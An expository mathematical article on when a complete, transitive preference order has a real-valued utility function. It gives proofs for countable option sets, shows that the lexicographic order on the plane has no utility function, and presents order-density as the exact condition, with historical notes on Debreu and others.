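# When a preference order has a real-valued utility function, and why the lexicographic order has none

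## Preference orders and what it means to represent them by numbers

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns real numbers to options so that better options get higher numbers. Suppose an agent can compare any two options and its comparisons never run in a circle. Its ranking then has a utility function if there are finitely many options, or infinitely many that can be put in a list with a first option, a second, a third and so on. If the options cannot be listed this way, a utility function may not exist. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu published conditions that guarantee one. Suppes (1955), reviewing the volume that contained Debreu's paper, noted that the lexicographic order on the points of the plane has no utility function. This order compares two points by their first coordinates and uses the second coordinates only when the first are tied.

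### Rankings

Begin with a set of options, which may be meals, sums of money, policies or anything else an agent might choose between. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, suggest thinking of an individual's preferences as the answers to a questionnaire with one question for each pair of options. The answers fix a relation "at least as good as", for which the usual symbol is ≽. The relation is a preference order if it has two properties:

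- Completeness: for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z, also x ≽ z.

The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. The agent is indifferent between x and y, written x ∼ y, when both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold. Because ≽ is complete, exactly one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x and x ∼ y holds for every pair x, y.

Suppose the options are a fig, a pear and a plum, and an agent prefers the fig to both of the others and likes the pear and the plum equally well. These preferences, written fig ≻ pear, fig ≻ plum and pear ∼ plum, form a preference order. An agent who preferred the fig to the pear, the pear to the plum and the plum to the fig would also have compared every pair, but those preferences violate transitivity.

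Indifference is transitive because ≽ is. If x ∼ y and y ∼ z, then x ≽ y ≽ z gives x ≽ z, and z ≽ y ≽ x gives z ≽ x, so x ∼ z. Indifference therefore sorts the options into classes of equally good options, with each option in exactly one class. Here the classes are {fig} and {pear, plum}. Of any two options in different classes, one is strictly better than the other.

The proof below relies mostly on one consequence, that if x ≽ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Transitivity gives x ≽ z. If z ≽ x also held, then z ≽ x ≽ y would give z ≽ y, which contradicts y ≻ z.

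Both properties are idealizations, and transitivity of indifference is the easier one to doubt. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives the example of a person who takes coffee black. This person may be indifferent between no grains of sugar and one, between one grain and two, and so on, yet still prefer no sugar to a thousand grains. If indifference were transitive, the person would be indifferent between no sugar and a thousand grains. Fishburn shows that some orders of this kind can still be represented numerically when the options are countable, provided each option is assigned an interval of numbers instead of a single number. The agent then prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's interval lies wholly above the second's.

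According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent actually has, so it does not require completeness, which demands a judgment about every pair. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that an agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without violating transitivity or any other rational requirement. The lexicographic order is both complete and transitive, so its lack of a utility function needs a different explanation.

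### Numbers that record a ranking

A utility function for ≽ is a function u from options to real numbers such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. A preference order that has a utility function is called representable. For the three fruits, one utility function is u(fig) = 2 and u(pear) = u(plum) = 1.

Only preference orders can be represented by a utility function. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and "at least as great as" is transitive among numbers, so any relation that a utility function represents must also be complete and transitive. Fishburn points out that this holds for sets of any size. The agent with the circular fruit preferences would need u(fig) > u(pear) > u(plum) > u(fig), which no three numbers satisfy. The remaining question is whether completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist.

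To check that a function u represents a preference order, it is enough to verify that x ∼ y implies u(x) = u(y) and that x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y). The definition in Voorneveld and Weibull's *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (2016) uses these two implications. The converse implications follow from them. If u(x) > u(y), for instance, then x ∼ y is impossible because it would give u(x) = u(y), and y ≻ x is impossible because it would give u(y) > u(x). The only remaining possibility is x ≻ y.

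With finitely many options, we can define a utility function by letting u(x) be the number of options strictly worse than x. If two options are equally good, the same options are worse than each of them, so they get the same number. If x ≻ y, then everything worse than y is also worse than x, and y is worse than x but not worse than itself, so u(x) is at least u(y) + 1. For the fruits, this gives 2, 0 and 0.

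The recipe gave 2, 0 and 0 where the earlier assignment was 2, 1 and 1, and both are equally correct. If u represents ≽ and f is strictly increasing, meaning that f(s) > f(t) whenever s > t, then the function that assigns f(u(x)) to each x also represents ≽. Conversely, if u and v both represent ≽, then v is a strictly increasing transformation of u, given by the function f defined on the values of u by f(u(x)) = v(x). This f is well defined because two options with the same u-value are equally good and so have the same v-value, and it is strictly increasing because u and v agree on which of two options is better. A utility function that is determined only up to strictly increasing transformations is called "ordinal".

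The numbers therefore do not measure strength of preference. If an apple is ranked below the other fruits, the assignments 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1000, 1, 1, 0 (fig, pear, plum, apple) record the same preferences. But the step from pear to fig is as large as the step from apple to pear in the first assignment and 999 times as large in the second, so we cannot learn anything about the agent from the relative sizes of the steps. Osborne and Rubinstein note that the preferences themselves contain information only about the ranking of the alternatives, not about the intensity of the individual's feelings. An agent may well have views about intensity, but these would have to be added as extra data. Fishburn treats them in a separate chapter, which starts by comparing the difference in preference between one pair of options with the difference between another pair. The utilities whose averages rank lotteries,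 covered in a later section, also contain more information than an order.

Any order that has a utility function has one whose values all lie between −1 and 1. If u is a utility function for the order, then so is f(u), where f(t) = t/(1 + |t|), because f is strictly increasing and maps every real number into that range. So when an order has no utility function, the reason is never that the numbers would have to be too large or too small.

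### Options that can be listed

A set is countable if it is finite or if its members can be put in a list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, in which every member appears at some finite position. The even numbers are countable, and so are all the whole numbers, positive and negative, which can be listed as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on.

Counting the worse options no longer works for infinite sets. If an agent ranks the integers by size, every option has infinitely many others below it, so every count is infinite. Voorneveld and Weibull keep the idea that a better option has a larger set of options below it, but they measure the size of that set differently. They give each option a positive weight, and the weights shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

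**Theorem.** Every preference order on a countable set has a utility function.

Proof. List the options as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, give the option xₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and let

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n such that x ≻ xₙ.

The value u(x) is a real number because it is the sum of some of the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to at most 1.

Suppose x ∼ y. If x ≻ xₙ, then y ≽ x ≻ xₙ, so y ≻ xₙ by the consequence proved above. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that every option worse than y is worse than x. The sums defining u(x) and u(y) have the same terms, so u(x) = u(y).

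Suppose instead that x ≻ y. If y ≻ xₙ, then x ≽ y and y ≻ xₙ, so x ≻ xₙ. Hence the sum for x contains every term in the sum for y. It also contains one more. The option y is somewhere on the list, say at position k, and its weight 2⁻ᵏ counts towards u(x), since x ≻ y, but not towards u(y), since y is not better than itself. So u(x) ≥ u(y) + 2⁻ᵏ > u(y). Both implications hold, and u represents the order. ∎

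The list does not have to follow the ranking. The table applies the formula to the four fruits, with fig ≻ pear ∼ plum ≻ apple, listed first in a haphazard order and then from best to worst.

| Option | Place in first list | u | Place in second list | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fig | 3rd | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16 | 1st | 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16 |
| Pear | 1st | 1/4 | 2nd | 1/16 |
| Plum | 4th | 1/4 | 3rd | 1/16 |
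| Apple | 2nd | 0 | 4th | 0 |

In the first list the pear has weight 1/2, the apple 1/4, the fig 1/8 and the plum 1/16. The fig is better than the other three, so its number is the sum of their weights. The pear and the plum are better only than the apple, so each gets the apple's weight, 1/4. Relisting the fruits changes their numbers but not how the numbers rank them. The step from pear to fig is 2.25 times the step from apple to pear in the first list and six times in the second. These ratios depend on how the options are listed, so only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

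Halving the weights is convenient, but any positive weights with a finite sum work. Voorneveld and Weibull use a variant in which an option's utility also includes its own weight and the weights of its equals, and they explain it to students with a chocolate bar. They break the bar in two and put one piece on the first option, break the remainder in two and put one piece on the second, and continue down the list. The utility of an option is the total chocolate on the options that are no better than it. The pieces total at most one bar, so every utility is finite.

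Fishburn proves the theorem differently, and Dean follows the same approach in outline in *Utility Maximization 2*. The proof assigns numbers to the options one at a time, in the order of the list. Suppose that the list begins pear, apple, fig, quince, and that the quince ranks between the pear and the fig. The pear gets 0. The apple is worse than everything so far and, as the second item, gets −2. The fig is better than everything so far and, as the third item, gets 3. The quince gets the first number between 0 and 3 in some fixed list of the fractions. Such a number always exists because there is a fraction between any two different numbers.

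Fishburn's version is also slightly stronger, because it requires only countably many indifference classes. An agent who ranks lengths of time only by the number of completed hours has uncountably many options but countably many indifference classes ("less than one hour", "at least one but less than two" and so on), so the theorem applies. It also applies however intricate the order is. Even a lexicographic order has a utility function if both attributes take only rational values, because there are countably many pairs of rational numbers.

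### Where the list runs out

Some sets are too large for any list. Two facts about numbers show where the boundary lies, and both return in the next section.

The first is that the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are countable, while the real numbers are not. To list the positive rationals, we can write them in a grid with 1/1, 1/2, 1/3, … in the first row, 2/1, 2/2, 2/3, … in the second, and so on. We then go through the grid one diagonal at a time, skipping any fraction equal to an earlier one. Each diagonal is finite, so every positive rational appears after finitely many steps. To include the rest, we start with zero and alternate between positive and negative rationals, as with the whole numbers.

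For the real numbers, Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that every list leaves something out. Take any list of real numbers and build a new number between 0 and 1, one decimal place at a time. In the nth place write 4 if the nth number on the list has a 5 there, and write 5 otherwise. The new number differs from the nth number on the list in the nth decimal place, for every n, so it is nowhere on the list. (Some numbers have two decimal expansions, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, but a number whose digits are all 4s and 5s has only one.)

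The second fact is that every interval of real numbers with positive length contains a rational. If a < b, some positive whole number q is large enough that 1/q < b − a. Consecutive fractions with denominator q are 1/q apart, so at least one of them lies between a and b.

The proof Dean gives that works through a list of the options fails for an uncountable set. It gives every option its number at some finite step, and when there are uncountably many options, some are never reached. In the proof by weights, the last step fails. That step shows that x scores higher than y because y is on the list and adds its positive weight to x's score but not to y's. An option that is not on the list has no weight, so if x ≻ y and neither y nor anything between them is on the list, x and y can get the same number.

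If every option has a positive weight and uncountably many options are worse than x, the weights of those worse options have an infinite sum, so the sum cannot serve as x's utility. Suppose instead that the sum were a finite number T. Then at most T of the worse options could weigh 1 or more, at most 2T could weigh 1/2 or more, at most 3T could weigh 1/3 or more, and so on. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so listing the options threshold by threshold would include them all, and the options worse than x would be countable.

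The formula therefore fails, but an order on an uncountable set may still have a utility function of some other kind. The simplest example is the real numbers in their usual order. Each real number has uncountably many others below it, and the function u(x) = x represents the order.

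## The lexicographic order on the plane and the proof that it has no utility function

If we give each real number a second attribute that matters only for breaking ties, the utility function can disappear.

### The order

Let the options be the points (a, b) of the plane, where a and b can be any real numbers. The lexicographic order compares two points by their first coordinates and consults the second coordinates only if the first are equal:

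(a, b) ≽ (c, d) exactly when a > c, or a = c and b ≥ d.

So (2, 5) ≻ (2, 4), and (2.001, 0) ≻ (2, 1000). No amount of the second attribute makes up for even the smallest loss of the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties. Zheng's *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* gives the example of Chinese college applications, in which students first rank universities and then choose majors.

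The definition needs the weak inequality b ≥ d. With b > d, no point would be at least as good as itself, so the relation would not be complete. Caley (2003) notes in *Ex 1.13*, a message in an online discussion of a textbook exercise, that the textbook's definition has this defect.

The lexicographic order is a preference order:

- Completeness: take any (a, b) and (c, d). If a and c differ, the point with the larger first coordinate is at least as good as the other. If a = c, the point with the larger second coordinate is, and if b = d as well, the two points are the same.
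- Transitivity: suppose (a, b) ≽ (c, d) ≽ (e, f). Then a ≥ c ≥ e. If either inequality is strict, then a > e, so (a, b) ≽ (e, f). If neither is strict, then a = c = e and b ≥ d ≥ f, so again (a, b) ≽ (e, f).

The agent is never indifferent between two distinct points. If (a, b) ≽ (c, d) and (c, d) ≽ (a, b), then neither a > c nor c > a, so a = c. Hence b ≥ d and d ≥ b, so b = d. Each indifference class is therefore a single point, rather than the curve economists usually draw through equally good bundles.

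A lexicographic order is still complete and transitive when there are more than two attributes. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that if an agent has a series of complete and transitive criteria and ranks any two options by the first criterion that separates them, the resulting ranking is also complete and transitive. The series may be infinite, as long as there is always an earliest criterion among those that separate two options.

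Rizza's *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (2015) describes the ordered plane as a real line with another copy of the real line attached at each point. The copy attached at a is the vertical line of points with first coordinate a. Every point on the vertical line at 2 is better than every point on the vertical line at 1.999. A utility function would have to fit all these vertical lines into one real line, in order and without overlap.

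### The proof

The function u(a, b) = a + εb does not represent the lexicographic order for any positive ε, even one so small that the second attribute counts for very little. The point (ε/2, 0) is better than (0, 1) because its first attribute is larger, but it gets only ε/2, while (0, 1) gets ε. More complicated formulas also fail.

**Theorem.** The lexicographic order on the plane has no utility function.

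Proof. Suppose that u is a utility function for the order.

1. For every real number a, (a, 1) ≻ (a, 0), so u(a, 0) < u(a, 1). Let I(a) be the interval of numbers strictly between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1). It has positive length.
2. If a < c, then (c, 0) ≻ (a, 1), so u(a, 1) < u(c, 0). The whole of I(a) therefore lies below the whole of I(c), and the two intervals have no number in common.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number. Fix a list q₁, q₂, q₃, … of all the rationals, and let r(a) be the first rational on the list that lies in I(a).
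4. If a < c, then r(a) < u(a, 1) < u(c, 0) < r(c). Different real numbers therefore get different rationals.
5. Each real number a now has a place of its own, the place of r(a) on the list of rationals. Taking the real numbers in the order of their places gives a list of all the real numbers. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list exists, so there is no such u. ∎

In step 3 we pick a rational from each of uncountably many intervals. This kind of step sometimes needs the axiom of choice, which guarantees that we can pick one member from every set in a collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. The proof does not need the axiom, because we can use the rule of picking the first rational on the list that lies in each interval.

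We assumed only that u represents the order, so the contradiction follows even if u is discontinuous or impossible to write down.

After step 2, we can also finish the proof by adding up the lengths of the intervals. As the previous section showed, if the order has a utility function, it has one whose values all lie between −1 and 1. The intervals I(a) would then fit without overlap into a stretch of length 2. Uncountably many positive lengths cannot have a finite total, for the same reason that uncountably many positive weights cannot, so there would be only countably many intervals. But there is one for every real number, so the order has no utility function.

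### Which lexicographic orders have a utility function

Changing the values that the two attributes can take shows which part of the example causes the problem.

Suppose both attributes are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Then u(a, b) = 10a + b represents the lexicographic order. For example, u(3, 7) = 37. The formula works because each step up in the first attribute adds 10, while the second attribute adds at most 9.

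If both attributes can be any whole number from 0 upwards, 10a + b no longer works, since it gives (0, 11) the value 11 and the better point (1, 0) only 10. Any larger multiplier also fails once b is large enough. The function u(a, b) = a + b/(b + 1) works instead, because the fraction b/(b + 1) takes the values 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … as b increases from 0, always rising and never reaching 1. There are countably many pairs of whole numbers, so the theorem of the previous section already implied that some utility function exists.

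That theorem does not apply if the first attribute is a whole number and the second can be any real number, because there are now uncountably many points and no ties. Zheng gives the function

u(a, b) = a + arctan(b)/π.

The arctangent's values lie strictly between −π/2 and π/2, so the second term lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. If c is a larger whole number than a, then u(c, d) > c − 1/2 ≥ a + 1/2 > u(a, b), whatever b and d are. If the first coordinates are equal, u correctly orders the points by their second coordinates, because the arctangent is strictly increasing.

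In both formulas, each value of the first attribute has an interval of length 1 to itself. This is impossible if the first attribute can be any rational number, because there are infinitely many rationals between any two of them. But the intervals do not have to be equally long. List the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and reserve an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ for qₙ. If a is the rational at place k on the list, let

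u(a, b) = (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with qₙ < a) + 2⁻ᵏ · g(b), where g(b) = 1/2 + arctan(b)/π.

The sum marks where a's interval begins, and g(b), which lies strictly between 0 and 1, fixes the position within that interval. If c > a, the sum for c includes every term in the sum for a, plus a's own weight, 2⁻ᵏ. So u(c, d) is greater than the sum for a plus 2⁻ᵏ, which is greater than u(a, b). If the first coordinates are equal, the values of g determine the order. Zheng gives a similar formula for rational first coordinates between 0 and 1, but the printed version adds the weights of the rationals listed before a, when it should add the weights of those smaller than a. If the list begins 0, 1, 1/2, the printed formula ranks every point with first coordinate 1/2 above every point with first coordinate 1.

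The corrected formula almost works for the whole plane if we leave out the last term when a is irrational. Points with different first coordinates still get numbers in the right order, because there is a rational between any two different real numbers. So do points that share a rational first coordinate. The only mistakes are ties between points that share an irrational first coordinate. Any function that never ranks a worse point above a better one must leave some of these ties, because by the argument about room it can give (a, 0) and (a, 1) different numbers for only countably many values of a.

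The proof above uses only the values 0 and 1 for the second attribute. The lexicographic order therefore has no utility function even when the first attribute can be any real number and the second can only be 0 or 1. If the second attribute has only one possible value, u(a, b) = a represents the order.

If the first attribute is 0 or 1 and the second is any real number, Zheng's formula a + arctan(b)/π is a utility function, but none exists if the first is real and the second is 0 or 1. The options are two copies of the real line in both cases. One copy lies entirely above the other when the two-valued attribute has priority, but the copies interlock when the real-valued attribute does, with the two points that share a value of a next to each other in the order.

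| First attribute | Second attribute | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 | 10a + b |
| Whole numbers from 0 | Whole numbers from 0 | a + b/(b + 1) |
| Whole numbers | Real numbers | a + arctan(b)/π |
| Rational numbers | Real numbers | Weights of the rationals below a, plus 2⁻ᵏ · g(b) |
| 0 or 1 | Real numbers | a + arctan(b)/π |
| Real numbers | One value | a |
| Real numbers | 0 or 1 | None |
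| Real numbers | Real numbers | None |

For example, suppose a patient ranks treatments by how long they extend life and breaks ties in favor of painless treatments. If the patient counts survival in whole days, one utility function is the number of days, plus 1/2 if the treatment is painless. If survival can be any positive length of time and the patient cares about every difference, no utility function exists.

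Zheng proves that a lexicographic order on any finite number of real-valued attributes, each with infinitely many possible values, has a utility function if and only if every attribute except the last has countably many values.

One direction repeats the proof for the plane. Suppose an attribute other than the last has uncountably many values. If we fix the earlier attributes and choose two values of the next one, each value of the uncountable attribute needs its own interval. The argument uses only two values of the next attribute, so the rule also holds if each attribute has at least two values.

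For the other direction, Zheng constructs a countable set of options that separates all the others, a method the next section develops. The formula for rational first coordinates also works. If all attributes except the last have countably many values, there are countably many combinations of those values. We can list the combinations, give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and treat each one as a value of a single first attribute.

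### Dimension and indifference

Even with a single good, a preference order can have no utility function, so the lexicographic order does not lack one merely because the plane has two dimensions and the real line has one.

Cantor discovered a one-to-one correspondence between the points of the line and the points of the plane. Let φ(t) be the point of the plane paired with the number t. Suppose an agent chooses between amounts of one good and prefers s to t exactly when φ(s) is lexicographically better than φ(t). This ranking is complete and transitive because the lexicographic order is. If it had a utility function v, then assigning the value v(t) to each point φ(t) would give a utility function for the lexicographic order. No such function exists, so the agent's preferences over a single good have no utility function either.

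It is hard to imagine anyone having a preference built from Cantor's matching, because the matching scrambles the line. A simpler example is someone who wants a room to be as close to 20 degrees as possible and, of two temperatures equally far from 20, prefers the warmer. For each distance d > 0, a utility function u would need u(20 − d) < u(20 + d). If e is a greater distance than d, then 20 + e is worse than 20 − d, so u(20 + e) < u(20 − d). The intervals from u(20 − d) to u(20 + d) therefore do not overlap. There would be one for each of uncountably many distances, which is impossible because the real line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals. If the person did not care about the tie-break, minus the distance from 20 would be a utility function.

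A preference order on the plane can rank every pair of distinct points strictly and still have a utility function. The function must give every point a different number, and there are enough real numbers for that. Mandler constructs such orders in the plane and in higher dimensions, with utility functions that generalize the one-to-one maps that Cantor found. The lexicographic agent's lack of indifference therefore does not explain why the order has no utility function.

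We can build a function of this kind from decimal digits. Take the points (a, b) with both coordinates at least 0 and less than 1, and write each coordinate as a decimal, using the expansion that ends in zeros if there are two. Let u(a, b) be the decimal whose digits are the first digit of a, the first digit of b, the second digit of a, the second digit of b, and so on. The point (0.25, 0.90) gets 0.2950, and the point (0.27, 0.10) gets 0.2170. Different points get different numbers, so an agent who ranks points by u is never indifferent between two different points.

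This agent prefers (0.25, 0.90) to (0.27, 0.10), while a lexicographic agent has the opposite preference. Both compare points digit by digit, but in different orders. The agent with the utility function alternates between the coordinates, so it finds a difference between any two distinct points after finitely many digits. The lexicographic agent goes through all the infinitely many digits of the first coordinate before looking at any digit of the second.

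### History of the example

Debreu's chapter *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* is on pages 159 to 165 of *Decision Processes* (1954), which grew out of a University of Michigan seminar that met in Santa Monica in the summer of 1952. Suppes notes that Debreu's conditions for a utility function are topological, meaning they concern the continuity of preferences. The lexicographic order shows why Debreu needed some condition of this kind.

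Caley says Debreu's proof is in the chapter's first footnote, which he warns is short but "not easy!" He recommends the proof in the textbook *Microeconomic Theory* by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green. Debreu's collected papers, *Mathematical Economics*, reprint the chapter.

Mathematicians already knew the lexicographic order. Mandler cites work in set theory on lexicographic combinations of orders by Cuesta Dutari (1943, 1947) and Sierpinski (1949). He also credits Birkhoff (1948), alongside Debreu, with the exact condition for a utility function to exist.

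Debreu came to the question from general equilibrium theory, which studies whether prices exist at which supply equals demand for every good at once. In his Nobel lecture, published as Debreu (1984), *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, he recalls that Walras and his successors had argued that an equilibrium exists by counting equations and unknowns. This did not satisfy Debreu, who was trained in the rigor of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who rebuilt their subject from axioms.

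To make the theory rigorous, Debreu started from the consumer's preference relation and defined the utility function in terms of it. Earlier economists had often started from the utility function. According to the lecture, Leontief and Samuelson used differential calculus in 1947 to study when a utility function is a sum of separate functions, one for each good. This method assumes a smooth function from the start, so it does not address whether a utility function exists.

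Some textbooks continued to treat completeness and transitivity as sufficient long after 1954. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticizes the finance textbook by Fama and Miller for asserting that these two axioms guarantee a utility function when the options are lists of n real numbers. He calls the claim "totally false" and points out that a utility function can fail to exist even with a single good. He notes that these results were already known, and suggests that finance researchers may have missed them because the original papers were mathematically forbidding or appeared outside the mainstream finance literature.

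According to Mandler, the lexicographic order prompted John Chipman in 1960 to represent preferences by an ordered series of utility functions, in which the first function that gives two options different values determines which is preferred. Every preference order has a representation of this kind, and the lexicographic order on the plane needs only two functions, one for each coordinate.

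## Order-density, the exact condition for a utility function

The proofs so far used the rational numbers, a countable set that separates all the real numbers. An order has a utility function exactly when some countable set of its own options separates all of its options.

Call a set Z of options order-dense if, whenever x ≻ y, some member z of Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y.

**Theorem.** A preference order has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset.

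The member z may be x or y itself, or another option as good as one of them. If the set of options is countable, the whole set is a countable order-dense subset of itself, so the theorem covers the countable case. On the real line in its usual order, the rationals are order-dense. Among the four fruits ranked fig ≻ pear ∼ plum ≻ apple, the set containing only the pear is order-dense. The pear lies between the fig and the apple, and every other pair of unequally ranked fruits includes either the pear or the plum, which is as good as the pear.

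The lexicographic order on the plane has no countable order-dense subset. For every real number a, (a, 1) ≻ (a, 0), and any z with (a, 1) ≽ z ≽ (a, 0) has first coordinate a. An order-dense set must therefore contain, for each real a, a point with first coordinate a, so it is uncountable.

### From a countable subset to a utility function

Suppose Z is a countable order-dense subset. List its members as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and let

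u(x) = (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with x ≽ zₙ) + (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with x ≻ zₙ).

Each sum is at most 1. A member of Z adds nothing to x's score if it is better than x, its weight if it is exactly as good as x, and twice its weight if it is worse.

We now prove that u represents the order. If x ∼ y, then x and y are at least as good as the same members of Z and better than the same members of Z, so u(x) = u(y).

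Suppose x ≻ y. If y ≽ zₙ, then x ≽ zₙ, and if y ≻ zₙ, then x ≻ zₙ. So each sum is at least as large for x as for y. Because Z is order-dense, some zₖ satisfies x ≽ zₖ ≽ y, and there are two cases.

- If x ≻ zₖ, the second sum for x includes 2⁻ᵏ. The second sum for y does not, because zₖ ≽ y rules out y ≻ zₖ. The second sum is larger for x.
- If x ∼ zₖ, the first sum for x includes 2⁻ᵏ. The first sum for y does not, because y ≽ zₖ would give y ≽ x. The first sum is larger for x.

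Either way u(x) ≥ u(y) + 2⁻ᵏ. ∎

Neither sum is enough by itself. The table applies the formula to the four fruits with the pear as the only member of Z, so the pear has weight 1/2.

| Option | Sum for "at least as good as" | Sum for "better than" | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fig | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pear | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Plum | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum for "at least as good as" gives the fig and the pear the same value, and the sum for "better than" gives the pear and the apple the same value. The formula for countable sets needed only the "better than" sum because its list included every option.

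Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, use a more general version of this construction. They list sets of options that are closed upwards (anything at least as good as a member is a member) and add a weight to x's score for every listed set that contains x. The formula above uses two such sets for each z in Z: the options at least as good as z, and the options better than z.

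Voorneveld and Weibull extend their weights for countable sets in another way, using an outer measure, which gives every set a size by covering it with simpler sets of known size. The resulting utility function represents the preferences whenever any function does.

The theorem often makes it easy to show that a utility function exists without finding a formula. Take the lexicographic order in which the first attribute is rational and the second is any real number, and let Z be the set of points with two rational coordinates. Suppose (a, b) ≻ (c, d). If a = c, there is a rational q between d and b, so (a, q) lies between the two points. If a > c, then (a, b) ≻ (a, q) ≻ (c, d) for any rational q below b. So Z is countable and order-dense, and the order has a utility function. The same idea proves half of Zheng's rule for longer lists of attributes. When every attribute except the last has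 countably many values, the points whose last attribute is rational form a countable order-dense set.

Older proofs first number the members of Z, by the method for countable sets, and then fit in the remaining options. An option b outside Z gets the midpoint between the least upper bound of the numbers below it and the greatest lower bound of the numbers above it. This can produce a false tie. Suppose the members of Z below b have the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and a, the worst member of Z above b, has the number 1. Both bounds are then 1, so b also gets 1, although a ≻ b.

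The remedy is to move such options into Z before numbering anything. Countably many moves are enough, because each member a of Z can be the worst member above only one indifference class of options outside Z. If a were the worst member above both b and a better option b′ outside Z, some member of Z would lie strictly between b′ and b, and that member would be worse than a but still above b. The proofs that Birkhoff outlined in 1948 and Debreu published in 1954 work roughly like this.

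### From a utility function to a countable subset

For the other direction, suppose u is a utility function. We need a countable set of options that separates all the others, and we can use the rationals to find it.

A pair x ≻ y is a jump if no option lies strictly between x and y. Among the whole numbers, 4 and 3 form a jump. In the lexicographic order, so do (a, 1) and (a, 0) when the second attribute can only be 0 or 1.

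Proof.

1. There are countably many intervals with rational endpoints, because there are countably many pairs of rationals. For each such interval that contains the utility of at least one option, choose one option whose utility lies in it. Let A be the set of chosen options.
2. Suppose x ≻ y and some option w lies strictly between them. Choose rationals p and q with u(y) < p < u(w) < q < u(x). The interval from p to q contains u(w), so A has a member a with p < u(a) < q. Hence x ≻ a ≻ y.
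3. If x ≻ y is a jump, the interval from u(y) to u(x) contains no utility values. Two different intervals of this kind cannot overlap. If they did, an end of one would lie inside the other, but the ends are utility values. Each interval contains a rational, so there are countably many of them.
4. For each of these intervals, choose an option whose utility is the upper end. Let B be the set of these options. If x ≻ y is a jump, B has a member b with u(b) = u(x), so x ∼ b ≻ y.
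5. The set of options in A or B is countable, because we can alternate between a list of A and a list of B. By steps 2 and 4 it is order-dense. ∎

The set A alone may be too small. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, with higher numbers better. Then 2 and 1 form a jump. Every rational interval around 1 or around 2 contains other options, so A may contain neither number, and then no member of A separates them.

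In step 1 we have to choose options instead of using the rationals themselves, because an order-dense set can contain only options. For example, if the options are the irrational numbers in their usual order, u(x) = x is a utility function, but no rational is an option. In that case, step 1 picks an irrational from each rational interval. In general no rule determines which option to pick, so the proof needs the axiom of choice, though only for countably many sets.

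Step 2 needs completeness to infer x ≻ a ≻ y from the order of the three utilities. Suppose an agent can compare two amounts of money only when they differ by a whole number of dollars, and then prefers the larger. The function u(x) = x gives the preferred amount a higher number. But no amount lies between x and x + 1 in this preference order, so an order-dense set must contain x or x + 1 for every x with 0 ≤ x < 1, which makes it uncountable.

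Hack and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which one probability distribution ranks above another if it is more spread out. This ranking is incomplete. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a larger top probability than (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) but a smaller total for the top two, so neither is more spread out. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is always higher for the more spread-out of two comparable distributions. Yet if there are more than two outcomes, every order-dense subset is uncountable.

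The proof that constructs a utility function from a countable order-dense subset does not use completeness. For an incomplete ranking, the same proof gives a function that assigns a higher value to the better of any two comparable options, but no single function can also show which options the agent cannot compare.

### Three definitions of density

Authors define density in an order in at least three ways, and the theorem is false for one of them. Suppose x ≻ y.

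- In the strict version, which goes back to Cantor, some z in Z satisfies x ≻ z ≻ y.
- In Birkhoff's version, some z in Z satisfies x ≻ z ≻ y, provided neither x nor y is in Z.
- In Debreu's version, the one used in the theorem above, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y.

The table compares them on three orders, each with higher numbers better. The last is the lexicographic order on pairs whose first coordinate is real and whose second is 0 or 1.

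| Options | Strict version | Birkhoff's version | Debreu's version | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | No set qualifies | All whole numbers | All whole numbers | u(a) = a |
| Real numbers | Rationals | Rationals | Rationals | u(a) = a |
| Real first coordinate, second 0 or 1 | No set qualifies | Only uncountable sets | Only uncountable sets | None |

The strict version wrongly rules out the whole numbers. Nothing lies strictly between 3 and 4, so even the set of all whole numbers is not dense in the strict sense, yet the order has the utility function u(n) = n. Under the other two versions, the even numbers are already order-dense, since one of any two neighbors is even and there is an even number between any two odd ones.

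A countable set that is dense in the strict sense is also order-dense in Debreu's sense, so the strict condition is sufficient for a utility function. It is necessary only if the order has no jumps. Without jumps, whenever x ≻ y there are options w and v with x ≻ w ≻ v ≻ y. A set that is dense in Debreu's sense has a member z with w ≽ z ≽ v, so x ≻ z ≻ y.

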